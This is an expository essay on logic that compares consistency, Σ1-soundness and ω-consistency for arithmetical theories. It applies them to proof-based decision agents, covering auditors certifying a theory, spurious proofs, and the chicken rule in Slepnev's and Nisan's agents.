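Soundness for more complicated sentences doesn't guarantee ω-consistency. Salehi shows that for every m, there is a theory with a computable list of axioms that is Σm-sound but ω-inconsistent. The construction starts from a true Πm+1 sentence, "every x has property Q", that does not follow from PA together with all true Πm sentences. The new theory consists of PA, the axiom "some x lacks Q", and an axiom "n has Q" for each ordinary number n. These axioms make it ω-inconsistent. The theory is still consistent with every true Πm sentence, because those sentences, together with PA, imply each axiom "n has Q" but don't imply that every x has Q. It is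 therefore Σm-sound, since the two conditions are equivalent, as in the case m=1.

### Kreisel's example: an ω-consistent theory that is not sound

Gödel showed that ω-consistency is stronger than consistency but, as Salehi observes, never explained why it is much weaker than soundness. The earliest printed proof of this that Salehi knows of is in a 1955 review by Kreisel.

Kreisel's proof uses the diagonal lemma. For any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, the lemma gives a sentence φ that PA proves equivalent to "φ has this property". Here the property is being ω-inconsistent when added to PA, so PA proves that φ is equivalent to "PA plus φ is ω-inconsistent".

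Suppose PA plus φ is ω-inconsistent. PA is sound, so the equivalence is true, and therefore φ is true. Then PA plus φ has only true axioms, so it is sound and hence ω-consistent, which contradicts the supposition. So PA plus φ is ω-consistent, and by the equivalence φ is false. Since φ is an axiom of PA plus φ, this ω-consistent theory has a false theorem.

φ is a Σ3 sentence. Written out, it states that there is some formula P such that, for every number n, there are some proofs in PA plus φ showing that a number with property P exists and that n is not one. Since ω-consistency guarantees Π3-soundness, a Σ3 sentence is about as simple as a false theorem of such a theory can be.

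We can turn φ into a claim about payoffs by assigning each formula P that expresses a property of numbers a policy that an agent could follow. In round n, the policy for P earns a payment as soon as a search finds two proofs in PA plus φ, one that some number has property P and one that n does not. The sentence "some policy earns a payment in every round" then means the same as "PA plus φ is ω-inconsistent". PA plus φ proves this sentence, but it is false, so every policy has at least one round in which the payment never comes.

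Since PA plus φ is ω-consistent, there is at least one policy for which it has no proof that a payment is missing. But this policy misses a payment too. To prove that, PA plus φ would have to prove that in some round the search goes on forever, and a theory can fail to prove a true sentence of that kind.

ω-consistency gives only limited protection against nonstandard witnesses. If an ω-consistent T proves "some number has property P", there is an ordinary number n for which T does not refute "n has property P", but the definition does not require n to have P. When P is something a computer can check, or has the form "every y passes this check", T refutes every false instance, so an unrefuted instance is true. For more complicated properties, an instance can be false without T refuting it, and then the only witnesses may be nonstandard.

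Salehi also proves that φ is equivalent in PA to the simpler sentence "PA is ω-inconsistent", so all three examples follow one pattern. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, PA plus "PA is not Σ1-sound" is Σ1-sound, and PA plus "PA is ω-inconsistent" is ω-consistent. Boolos explains that this happens because versions of Löb's theorem hold for all three notions, and the same system of propositional modal logic describes each.

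### The assumptions in terms of models

A theory is consistent if and only if it has a model, and sound if and only if the ordinary numbers are one of its models. It is Σ1-sound if and only if it has a model in which the programs that halt are exactly those that really halt.

To see this, suppose T is Σ1-sound. It is then consistent with each true Π1 sentence. Any finite number of true Π1 sentences combine into a single one, so T is consistent with them together. By compactness, T has a model in which all true Π1 sentences hold. No program that really runs forever halts in this model, while those that really halt do so in every model. Conversely, if T has such a model, every Σ1 theorem of T holds in it and is therefore true.

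The model can be nonstandard. PA plus "PA is not Σ1-sound" has a false axiom, so all its models are nonstandard. But in some of them, every program that halts does so after a standard number of steps, so the search machine never pays.

ω-consistency has no description of this sort. Salehi proves that there is no class of structures for which a theory is ω-consistent exactly when it has a model in the class. The proof looks at complete theories, those that prove or refute every sentence. Suppose a complete theory is ω-consistent and proves "some number has property P". Then it leaves "n has property P" unrefuted for some ordinary n, and since it is complete, it proves that sentence. One can repeat this, removing a quantifier each time, until only sentences that a computer can check remain, and the theory is right about those. So the only complete ω-consistent theory is the set of all true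 sentences of arithmetic.

Suppose there were a suitable class of structures. PA plus φ is ω-consistent, so it would have a model M in the class. The set of all sentences true in M also has M as a model, so it would be ω-consistent. Since this set is also complete, it would be the set of all true sentences of arithmetic. But it contains φ, which is false.

In a complete theory, then, every unrefuted witness is true. No proof-based agent can use this fact, because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory with a computable list of axioms is never complete.

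### Which payoff claims need which assumption

The table lists claims that T might prove about a machine. For each claim, it gives the weakest of the assumptions above under which every provable claim of that form is true.

| Claim that T proves | Form | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The machine pays within 1,000 steps | bounded check | consistency |
| The machine never charges a fine | Π1: every | consistency |
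| The machine pays eventually | Σ1: some | Σ1-soundness |
| The machine pays in every round | Π2: every, some | Σ1-soundness |
| From some round on, the machine charges no fines | Σ2: some, every | Σ2-soundness, which ω-consistency supplies |
| Some policy earns a payment in every round | Σ3: some, every, some | Σ3-soundness, which ω-consistency does not supply |

The agent can often rely on a weaker assumption if it requires a proof that names a witness for the leading existential quantifier. Trusting a proof of "from some round on, the machine charges no fines" requires Σ2-soundness, but "from round 1,000 on, the machine charges no fines" is a Π1 sentence, so consistency is enough. Similarly, trusting a proof of "policy 12 earns a payment in every round" requires only Σ1-soundness, which guarantees an ordinary payment time in each round. An agent choosing among policies has to pick a particular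 one, so it has little use for a proof that some unspecified policy is good. However, T may have no proof that names a witness, even when a suitable ordinary number exists.

ω-consistency does not appear in the table as an exact requirement for any kind of claim. For halting and payment it is more than the agent needs, since Σ1-soundness is enough. For fines that eventually stop, Σ2-soundness is enough, and there are Σ2-sound theories that are not ω-consistent. For the last claim ω-consistency is too weak.

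Gödel assumed ω-consistency to show that a theory does not refute G. If it did, it would prove that some number codes a proof of G while refuting this for each ordinary number. Boolos reports Kreisel's observation that 1-consistency is enough here, since a computer can check whether a number codes a proof. Visser's *On a Question of Hamkins'* (2025) lists both conditions among those that make a Gödel sentence undecidable, along with the minimal one that the theory does not refute the sentence. The logician Craig Smoryński, whom Salehi quotes, found the notion of ω-consistency "pointless", and Salehi largely agrees. An agent that wants to know whether a machine will pay is also asking about a property that a computer can check, and it needs Σ1-soundness.

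## What each assumption costs

An auditor certifying a proof-based agent can use any mathematics they find convincing, including mathematics that T cannot express. If the agent acts on proofs that machines pay, the auditor needs to know that T is Σ1-sound. Assuming ω-consistency or full soundness would cover more kinds of claim, but these assumptions are harder to state, test and justify.

### How much each assumption states

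Con(T) is Π1, as its definition shows: every number fails a mechanical check.

Σ1-soundness means that for every number p and every Σ1 sentence σ, if p codes a T-proof of σ, then some number is a witness to σ. A computer can check whether p codes the proof and whether a given number is a witness. Σ1-soundness is therefore a Π2 sentence, because it has the form "for every p and σ, there is a number such that" followed by a condition a computer can check.

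T is ω-inconsistent if there is some formula P such that T proves "some number has property P" and, for every n, some number codes a T-proof that n does not have P. The part after "such that" is Π2, and putting "there is some formula P" in front makes the whole statement Σ3. ω-consistency is the negation of this statement, so it is Π3, as Salehi also finds.

Rewording the assumptions cannot lower these counts. PA plus "PA is not Σ1-sound" is consistent with all true Π1 sentences together, so an auditor who added a complete list of the programs that run forever to PA still could not prove that PA is Σ1-sound. Likewise, PA plus "PA is not ω-consistent" is consistent with every true Σ3 sentence, so no such sentence is enough to prove in PA that PA is ω-consistent.

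A theory T is fully sound if every sentence it proves is true. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines truth. If one did, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own untruth, and that sentence would be true if and only if it was not. No formula of arithmetic defines soundness either. PA plus φ is sound exactly when φ is true, so a formula for soundness would yield one for truth.

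Arithmetic can define truth for sentences up to any fixed number of quantifier alternations. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) uses these partial truth predicates to write the Σn-soundness of T as a single sentence for each n, but no single sentence covers every n. The auditor can state full soundness as an infinite scheme, with one axiom □φ → φ for each sentence φ, or add a new symbol for truth. The second option requires axioms for the new symbol, which the auditor also has to trust.

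### How a failure would show

If T is inconsistent, a program that lists T's theorems will eventually print 0=1, but failing to find a contradiction does not prove that T is consistent, however long the program runs. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (Chow 2018) recounts how the Princeton mathematician Edward Nelson announced a proof that PA, and even a small part of a much weaker theory, was inconsistent. A correct proof would have settled the matter with a finite derivation that anyone could check, but Nelson later withdrew the claim.

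A failure of Σ1-soundness never shows up in this way. However long the auditor waits without seeing the search machine pay, the theorem that it pays may be false or the payment may just be late. The auditor can confirm each theorem whose program halts, but even a sound theory leaves some theorems unconfirmed because their programs are still running.

Deadlines would help if the auditor could justify them. Suppose a computable rule assigns a deadline to each T-proof that a program halts. If T proved that the rule always gives a deadline and that the program always meets it, T would prove its own Σ1-soundness. A consistent T cannot prove this, so the auditor would need to justify the deadlines some other way.

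The argument that PA is consistent, and that the search machine therefore never pays, shows that PA plus ¬Con(PA) proves something false. An auditor with an oracle for the halting problem would not need this argument. The auditor could go through T's proofs that programs halt, ask the oracle about each program, and after finitely many questions find one that never halts.

Even that oracle is not enough in general to show that T is ω-inconsistent. Given a formula P and a T-proof of "some number has property P", the auditor can use the oracle to check whether T refutes "0 has P", "1 has P" and so on. But the auditor needs a yes for every number, and checking them one by one would never end. The auditor therefore needs a general argument that covers all the numbers at once, like the argument that the machine charging fines always reaches another fine.

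### What one has to believe

A consistent T proves none of these assumptions about itself. T can prove that each implies Con(T), so if T proved any of them, it would also prove Con(T), which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Con(T) is itself a kind of soundness claim, because if T is consistent, all its Π1 theorems are true. *A classification of incompleteness statements* (2024) states Gödel's theorem in terms of soundness, saying that a Π1-sound theory cannot prove its own Π1-soundness if it is sufficiently strong and a program can list its axioms.

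*The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021) gives a two-line argument that PA is sound. Every axiom of PA is true and every rule of inference preserves truth, so every theorem is true. Soundness implies all the weaker assumptions. PA can't express the argument, because it uses truth for all arithmetical sentences at once. ZFC can, because the numbers form a set in set theory, and one can define which sentences are true of them.

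A formal proof in ZFC doesn't help someone with serious doubts, though. The Σ1-soundness of PA is a Π2 sentence, so the auditor who relies on ZFC's proof of it has to assume that ZFC's Π2 theorems are true, which amounts to assuming that ZFC is Σ1-sound. Since ZFC proves everything that PA proves, that assumption already implies that PA is Σ1-sound. Only the two-line argument is persuasive, and only to people who accept that every sentence about all the numbers is definitely true or false.

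In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen found a proof that does not use truth for all sentences. It uses ordinals, which continue the counting sequence past the ordinary numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω+1, and much later ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The first ordinal after all such towers of ω is ε0. Ordinary numbers can code the ordinals below ε0, and a computer can tell which of any two is larger.

A descending sequence of ordinals always ends. From ω, the first step down lands on a natural number, say 5,000, and then at most 5,000 steps remain. Descents from larger ordinals below ε0 can take far longer. Transfinite induction up to ε0 is the principle that if a property holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then it holds of every ordinal below ε0.

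As *Goodstein revisited* (2014) explains, Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε0 to every derivation in PA and defined a procedure for reducing derivations. Reducing a derivation of a contradiction gives another derivation of a contradiction, with a smaller ordinal. A contradiction in PA would therefore produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals, which transfinite induction up to ε0 rules out. The proof needs this induction only for properties that a simple kind of program can check. The rest of the proof can be carried out in primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weak enough for finitists, who accept only elementary reasoning about finite objects.

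PA proves transfinite induction up to each particular ordinal below ε0, but not up to ε0. The auditor therefore has to assume only a little more than PA, and can then prove more than consistency. *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021) notes that Gentzen's techniques also yield 1-consistency. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) reports a theorem of Kreisel and Lévy that PA proves Gentzen's induction principle equivalent to the Σ1-soundness of PA.

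An auditor who believes this principle can certify an agent that acts on PA's proofs about payoffs. The principle isn't enough to prove ω-consistency, because adding a true Π2 axiom to PA never is. Some mathematicians have doubted even that PA is consistent. According to Chow, the Fields Medalist Vladimir Voevodsky regarded the existing consistency proofs as suspect.

### Reflection and the regress

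An auditor who has come to believe that T is sound may want to give T the benefit of this belief. Axioms that do so are called reflection principles. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, distinguish two kinds:

- Local reflection consists of the axioms □φ → φ, one for each sentence φ.
- Uniform reflection has an axiom for each formula φ(x), stating that for every number x, if T proves φ of the numeral for x, then φ(x) holds.

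Uniform reflection lets us derive a single general theorem from many separate ones. Let φ(x) be "the search machine has not paid by step x". PA proves that, for every number n, φ(n) has a proof in PA. Uniform reflection for PA then implies that the machine never pays.

Let T₀ be T, and let T₁ be T₀ plus reflection for T₀. T₁ proves Con(T₀) but, if it is consistent, doesn't prove Con(T₁). Adding reflection for T₁ gives T₂, which proves Con(T₁) but, if it is consistent, doesn't prove Con(T₂), and so on. An agent reasoning within one of these theories runs into this regress when it tries to trust that theory or a successor that uses it.

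In 1939, Alan Turing studied what happens when the sequence continues past all the finite stages. Combining T₀, T₁, T₂ and the rest gives a theory Tω, and adding reflection for Tω gives Tω+1. This appears very powerful, because Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence, the sequence can be set up, starting from PA, so that Tω+1 proves it.

The result depends on the program that lists the theories making up Tω. Let φ be a true Π1 sentence. The program lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on while checking the instances of φ. If it ever finds a counterexample, it adds Tω+1 to the list. Tω would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. Since Tω+1 proves that Tω is consistent, it also proves that φ has no counterexample, and hence proves φ.

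Because φ is true, the program never departs from the ordinary list. But the auditor can't know this without knowing that φ is true. Someone who doubts φ has just as much reason to doubt that this Tω is the intended theory.

Turing conjectured that iterating local reflection would eventually prove every true sentence of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962, but showed that iterating uniform reflection does prove them all. This result, too, depends on how one presents the stages. Pakhomov and colleagues give simpler proofs and work out how long the sequences have to be. Some single paths through the stages even prove every arithmetical truth, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) points out that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths. The regress gives an auditor stronger theories, but the auditor needs a new reason to trust each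 one.

### Adding a true axiom

If T is sound, it stays sound when we add reflection for T, because the new axioms are true. If we assume something weaker, such as consistency, adding a true axiom can make T inconsistent.

If a theory T is Σ1-sound, it remains Σ1-sound after adding any true Π1 sentence π. Suppose T plus π proves a Σ1 sentence σ. Then T proves "¬π or σ", which is also a Σ1 sentence, so it is true. Since π is true, σ must be true. The same holds for adding a true Σ2 axiom, because it follows from a true Π1 sentence that names the witness.

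This matters for an agent that learns from others. If a reliable informant reports that some program never halts, an agent with a Σ1-sound theory can add the report to its axioms and still rely on proofs of payment. Adding the report to a theory that is only consistent can make it inconsistent. For example, if an agent that uses PA plus ¬Con(PA) is told that the search machine never pays and adds this to its axioms, its theory becomes inconsistent and proves every statement.

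The three unsound theories from the earlier comparison show where each assumption fails. Each is PA plus one false axiom, so adding that axiom's true negation produces a contradiction.

| Assumption about T | True axioms that preserve it | True axiom that can make T inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | all Σ1 | "PA is consistent" (Π1) |
| Σ1-soundness | all Σ2, including Π1 | "PA is Σ1-sound" (Π2) |
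| ω-consistency | all Σ3, including Π2 | "PA is ω-consistent" (Π3) |
| Soundness | all | none |

The entry for ω-consistency comes from Salehi, who also shows that Σ3 is the limit. ω-consistency is therefore more robust than Σ1-soundness, but it can still fail when the agent learns a true sentence beyond Σ3.

An auditor can do this damage while trying to help. Suppose the agent reasons in T, which is PA plus the axiom "PA is not Σ1-sound". T is Σ1-sound, so the agent's proofs of payment are reliable. The auditor establishes that T is Σ1-sound and adds this to T as a new axiom. The new axiom is true, but it implies that PA is Σ1-sound, because T contains PA. This contradicts the axiom T already had, so the extended theory is inconsistent and the agent's proofs of payment are no longer reliable.

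### Does Con(PA) ask too much?

If PA could prove its own consistency, we would need to assume less. Artemov (2025) argues in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* that logicians have been using the wrong sentence to express consistency. PA is consistent if no derivation ends in 0=1, and every derivation has an ordinary number as its code. Con(PA) also rules out nonstandard codes for a derivation of 0=1.

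Artemov replaces Con(PA) with an infinite list: "0 does not code a proof of 0=1", "1 does not code a proof of 0=1", and so on. PA proves every sentence on the list, so adding the list to PA yields no new theorems, whereas adding Con(PA) gives a stronger theory.

Artemov requires a selector proof, not just a separate proof of each sentence, before the whole list counts as proved. A selector proof consists of a program that turns any number n into a PA-proof of the nth sentence, and a single PA-proof that the program always succeeds. *Provability of Consistency* describes such a program. Given a derivation, the program finds a limit on the complexity of the formulas in it and picks a partial truth predicate that covers them all. It then shows, line by line, that every formula in the derivation is true according to this predicate. Since 0=1 is not true according to the predicate, the derivation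 doesn't end in 0=1.

Artemov concludes that PA proves its own consistency and that Gödel's theorem rules out only "compact" proofs, in which the selected proofs all use one fixed finite set of PA's axioms. The survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) credited the work with partly vindicating David Hilbert's program to secure mathematics through elementary consistency proofs.

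The argument about nonstandard codes is weaker than it looks. Nonstandard elements make Con(PA) harder to prove, but they don't change its meaning for the ordinary numbers, where it is true exactly when PA is consistent. Artemov also shows that PA proves Con(PA) equivalent to a single arithmetic sentence, "every sentence on the list is true." The remaining disagreement is over whether a selector proof of the list counts as a proof of consistency.

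When the first version appeared in 2019, Chow (2019, *Forward*) commented on a mailing list for logicians that this kind of thing had long been known. On the same list, the philosopher Riki Heck raised the sharper objection that even a plainly inconsistent theory passes the test. A fragment of PA proves, for every n, that PA plus the axiom 0=1 proves "n does not code a proof of 0=1 in this theory". If the theory is inconsistent, it proves everything, including this statement. If it is consistent, n does not code such a proof, and the theory can verify that.

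Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, answered that Riki Heck had mistaken a technical notion for the real proposal. Heck replied that the proof Artemov offered was just an informal version of the same thing. *Provability of Consistency* now accepts that some selectors are tricks of the kind Heck described, and requires the selector to come from a genuine informal proof of consistency. A proof checker can't determine whether an informal proof is genuine, so the auditor has to judge that.

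Grobner (2026) makes the distinction more formal in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*. A better selector extracts the finitely many axioms that a derivation uses and relies on a proof that those axioms are consistent. Grobner shows that such selectors exist for ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) and for every theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA and has a computable list of axioms. One such theory is PA plus ¬Con(PA), which leads the agent to the search machine.

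Gadsby measures how much selector proofs can do, without taking a side on what counts as consistency. Let F be a property that a computer can check. T has a selector proof of the list F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then every number has F". When T is PA and the list expresses PA's consistency, this condition becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", which gives an auditor who doubts PA no reason for reassurance. The same equivalence explains why PA has no selector proof that PA plus Con(PA) is consistent. If PA had one, PA plus Con(PA) would prove its own consistency.

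Selector proofs add no theorems to PA, so an agent that acts on PA's theorems behaves exactly as before. The auditor also cannot use the same method to certify Σ1-soundness. Written as a list, Σ1-soundness has an entry "if n codes a T-proof of σ, then σ" for each number n and each Σ1 sentence σ. T proves every entry, even if T is not Σ1-sound. If n codes a T-proof of σ, then T proves σ, and otherwise T proves that n does not code one. For example, PA plus ¬Con(PA) proves "if n codes a proof that the search machine pays, then it pays" for every n, because it proves that the machine pays.

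## What agents with the chicken rule need from their theory

If an agent's theory T is Σ1-sound, the agent can rely on a proof that a machine pays. But to choose well, it must also compare the action it takes with those it rejects, and even a sound theory can prove misleading things about the rejected actions. Nesov and Slepnev used the chicken rule to prevent this. For an agent with two or more actions, the rule requires T to be more than consistent, and Σ1-soundness is sufficient but stronger than necessary.

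### A choice between 5 and 10

An agent can take 5 or 10, and its payoff is the amount it takes. It uses PA as its theory and has a provability oracle but no chicken rule. For each action a, it asks the oracle about the possible payoffs one at a time and records the first u for which PA proves A()=a → U()=u. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

The agent may not take 10, even though PA proves A()=5 → U()=5 and A()=10 → U()=10. If PA also proves A()≠10, then it proves A()=10 → U()=u for every u, and the agent may check u=0 before u=10. Decision theorists call a proof of "if I take 10, I get 0" spurious, because it relies only on the premise being false.

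Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how Löb's theorem can produce a spurious proof. Suppose the agent asks about payoff 5 first for taking 5, and about payoff 0 first for taking 10. The following argument can be carried out in PA:

1. Suppose PA proves A()=5.
2. Then PA proves A()≠10, and so it proves A()=10 → U()=0.
3. The agent asks about 0 first for taking 10, so it records 0 for that action.
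4. It records 5 for taking 5, because PA proves that payoff by calculation.
5. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes 5.

So PA proves □(A()=5) → A()=5, and by Löb's theorem it proves A()=5. PA is sound, so the agent takes 5. Every theorem in the argument is true, including A()=10 → U()=0, which holds because the agent never takes 10.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on the search order. They can't work for both actions, because PA would then also prove A()=10 and be inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen works out what an agent of this kind does for any search order. In the choice between 5 and 10, ignoring ties, it takes 5 exactly when the first payoff it checks for taking 10 is lower than both 5 and the first payoff it checks for taking 5.

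A separate program that supplies the agent with proofs can cause the same trouble. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes such a case and credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the problem. Action 1 pays 5 and any other action pays 10. The agent takes an action if it receives a valid proof that the action is best. Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it doesn't it gets at most 5". The other program searches for a proof of X and gives it to the agent. If X has a proof, the agent takes action 1, which makes X true. The agent's theory can prove this, so by Löb's theorem the theory proves X, and the agent gets 5.

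This could happen by accident. Suppose the world program runs a long calculation before returning the payoff of 10. An ordinary proof that the other action is better must trace this calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it and be short. A search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may therefore find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ends in a payoff of 0 instead, the spurious proof leads the agent to the right action.

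### Slepnev's agent

Nesov had already worked out the chicken rule for agents without an oracle, in the form "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev's agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* combines it with an oracle for provability in T:

1. Go through the actions in a fixed order. If T proves A()≠a for some action a, return a at once.
2. For every action a, find a payoff u such that T proves A()=a → U()=u. If some action has no such payoff, break down.
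3. Return the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

A theory T rules out an action if it proves that the agent does not take it. In the choice between 5 and 10, if PA rules out 10, the chicken rule makes the agent take 10 (or 5, if PA rules that out too and the agent checks it first). Either way, PA would have proved something false. Since PA is sound, it has no proof that rules out 10, so it cannot derive the spurious payoff of 0 from one.

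Slepnev applies the agent to Newcomb's problem. As with the earlier agent that had a length limit, T proves from the code of U() that A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 and A()=2 → U()=1,000.

If T is sound, it proves no other payoffs. Suppose T proved A()=1 → U()=42. Since it also proves A()=1 → U()=1,000,000, it would prove A()≠1. The agent would then stop at step 1 and return an action that T proves it doesn't return, so T would have proved a false sentence. The same argument applies to any wrong payoff for action 2. So if T is sound, the agent finds exactly two payoffs, returns 1 and gets 1,000,000.

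Commenters suggested other fixes. One was to suppose that the agent has a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. Slepnev replied that copies of the agent would then need correlated randomness, which isn't realistic in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Another suggestion was to drop step 1 and have the agent choose only among actions that T doesn't rule out. But if T proves that the agent takes a certain action, that action is the only one left, and the agent takes it without comparing payoffs.

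Benson-Tilsen isn't fully satisfied with the chicken rule either. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its code. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious version is to take any action that has probability 0, but this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

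### Unsound or inconsistent?

Slepnev's post originally said that if the agent ever acted on the chicken rule, T would be inconsistent. A reader called Misha objected, and Slepnev changed "inconsistent" to "unsound".

Suppose the agent checks action 2 before action 1 and returns 1 because T rules out action 1. T has proved the false sentence A()≠1, so it is unsound. To be inconsistent, T would also have to prove A()=1. T can prove that it rules out action 1, since that is a true Σ1 sentence. But it would also need to prove that the agent got past action 2, and so that T does not rule out action 2. An inconsistent theory rules out every action, so this sentence implies Con(T), and a consistent T can't prove it.

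The correction is right, but Slepnev's proof needs far less than soundness. The obstacle in this example is that one sentence, Con(T), is missing, and this affects the agent only after it has passed the first action.

### One more level of consistency for each action

The comments on Slepnev's post contain the first two steps of a more exact answer. They assume that T can describe the agent's code and, using □, the oracle's answers.

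Let a be the first action the agent checks, and suppose T proves A()≠a. The chicken rule then makes the agent take a immediately. T proves □(A()≠a), because this is a true Σ1 sentence, and from the agent's code it derives A()=a. T therefore proves both A()≠a and A()=a, so it is inconsistent. This shows that the chicken rule picks the first action only if T is inconsistent, and T can prove this conditional.

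Let b be the second action, and suppose T rules it out. The theory T plus Con(T) proves that T is consistent, and therefore that T does not rule out the first action, a, so it proves that the agent reaches b. It also proves that T rules out b, and hence that A()=b. But T plus Con(T) contains T, so it also proves A()≠b and is therefore inconsistent.

The commenter who found this second step had proved it only for agents with two actions, but the argument above works however many actions follow b. It also extends to later actions. Let K₁ be T, and let each Kⱼ₊₁ be Kⱼ plus Con(Kⱼ). Suppose we have shown, for each of the first k actions, that T rules out action j only if Kⱼ is inconsistent, and that T can prove this. Now suppose T rules out action k+1. Kₖ₊₁ proves that K₁ to Kₖ are all consistent, so it proves that T rules out none of the first k actions and that the agent takes action k+1. But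 Kₖ₊₁ includes T, so it also proves that the agent does not take action k+1. So Kₖ₊₁ is inconsistent, and T can carry out this argument too.

Kₙ contains all the earlier theories, so an agent with n actions never acts on the chicken rule if Kₙ is consistent.

This is also the weakest condition that works. Suppose Kₙ is inconsistent, and let Kₖ be the first inconsistent theory in the list. Then the agent takes action k, whatever the payoffs are. If k is 1, T proves everything and so rules out the first action. If k is 2, T proves ¬Con(T), and therefore that the agent takes the first action, so it rules out the second. T is consistent, so it doesn't rule out the first, and the agent takes the second. For larger k, T proves that one of the theories before Kₖ is inconsistent, and therefore that the agent takes one of the actions before k. So T rules out action k but none before it, and the agent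 takes action k.

If T is Σ1-sound, all of these conditions hold. Σ1-soundness implies that T is consistent, so Con(T) is a true Π1 sentence. Adding a true Π1 axiom to a Σ1-sound theory leaves it Σ1-sound, so K₂ is Σ1-sound and therefore consistent. The same argument applies to K₃ and every later theory. An auditor who has certified T as Σ1-sound therefore doesn't need to check how many actions the agent has.

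In Newcomb's problem there are two actions, so Slepnev's proof works if we replace "T is sound" with "T plus Con(T) is consistent".

### Nisan's agent

Nisan uses this assumption, with PA as the theory. Under the chicken rule, Nisan's agent picks D if PA proves that it picks C, and picks C if PA proves that it picks D. Nisan shows that if PA plus Con(PA) is consistent, PA proves neither.

The first application is a choice in which C yields a and D yields b. Nisan shows that the agent picks C if and only if a is greater than b. PA proves both payoffs, so if a is greater, the agent has the proof it needs and picks C. If a is not greater, the agent would pick C only if PA also proved a wrong payoff. PA would then rule out one of the actions, contrary to the assumption.

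The second application is a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agent plays against itself. The two players use the same formula, but each has a label saying which player it is, so PA doesn't get the equality of their moves for free. Nisan's first proof that both players cooperate used Löb's theorem. Such an argument can go as follows, where C means cooperating and each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect:

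1. Suppose PA proves that the players make the same move.
2. Then PA proves, for each player, that C leads to 2 and D leads to 1.
3. If neither player acts on the chicken rule, both therefore pick C.
4. If one player acts on the chicken rule, so does the other, and they make the same move.

PA can prove step 4. If PA is inconsistent, it proves that neither player takes any action, so both take the action they check first. If PA is consistent but proves ¬Con(PA), it proves that both players take the first action and therefore not the second, so both take the second. Otherwise, neither player acts on the rule.

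So PA proves that if it proves the moves are the same, they are the same. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they are the same. Both players then find the proofs in step 2, and if PA plus Con(PA) is consistent, both cooperate. Slepnev pointed out that Löb's theorem isn't necessary here, and Nisan later posted a proof without it.

The agent picks D whenever it finds no proof that C is better, so it doesn't treat its two options alike. Nisan therefore also considered the game with the effects of C and D switched. The result for this game was at first a conjecture, but a proof in the comments shows that both players pick D, which is now the cooperative move.

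These results depend on the symmetry of the game. In the discussion of the 2011 agent, Slepnev wrote that players with different programs were a moderately difficult problem, and that there was "no foothold at all" for players with different payoffs.

### When the payoffs no longer matter

Suppose T is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", and an agent with the chicken rule reasons in T to choose between 5 and 10. T is consistent, but T plus Con(T) is inconsistent, because T proves that PA is inconsistent and therefore that T is inconsistent.

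Suppose the agent checks 10 first. T proves that T is inconsistent, so it proves that T rules out 10. From the agent's code, T then proves that the agent takes 10 by the chicken rule. T therefore proves that the agent doesn't take 5, which rules out 5.

The oracle reports which proofs actually exist. T is consistent, so it has no proof that the agent does not take 10, and the agent moves on. T does have a proof that the agent does not take 5, so the agent takes 5 without reaching the step where it would compare payoffs.

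If the agent checks 5 first, the same reasoning makes it take 10. It gets the better payoff only because of the order in which it checks its actions. If taking 10 cost the agent a million instead, it would still take 10.

This example has no search machine, and T's theorems about each action's payoff are correct. The nonstandard witness appears in the chicken rule's condition. In every model of T, some nonstandard element satisfies the formula for coding a proof that the agent does not take the first action. T therefore proves that the rule applies to that action, although no actual proof exists to trigger it.

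With more actions, a theory can fail further along the list. Let T be PA plus the false axiom "PA plus Con(PA) is inconsistent". T plus Con(T) is still consistent. To prove this, let S be PA plus Con(PA) plus the same false axiom. S is consistent because PA plus Con(PA) can't prove its own consistency. S also proves Con(T), because if T were inconsistent, PA would prove that PA plus Con(PA) is consistent. PA would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent, which contradicts Con(PA). S therefore proves every axiom of T plus Con(T), so T plus Con(T) is consistent.

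An agent with two actions can use this T without ever acting on the chicken rule, and it chooses a payoff of 10 over 5. An agent with three actions always takes the third one it checks. This is because T plus Con(T) contains PA plus Con(PA), which T proves inconsistent. T therefore proves that K₂ is inconsistent, which K₃ contradicts.

False claims about payoffs can still mislead the agent with two actions. For example, a machine could search for a contradiction in PA plus Con(PA) and pay 10 when it finds one. T proves that the machine pays, and the chicken rule has no effect, so the agent turns down a certain 5 and waits forever. The consistency of Kₙ ensures that the agent gets as far as comparing payoffs, but with or without the chicken rule, the agent needs Σ1-soundness to trust a proof that a payoff eventually arrives.

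### Why optimal agents follow the rule

An agent can follow the chicken rule without a separate step for it in its code. In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2017), Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, describes an agent with finitely many possible outcomes. The agent collects every provable claim of the form "if I take this action, this outcome results" and takes an action with the best outcome on the list. Abram Demski and Fallenstein explain in the comments that if the theory rules out an action, it also proves that the action leads to the best outcome, so the agent favors it.

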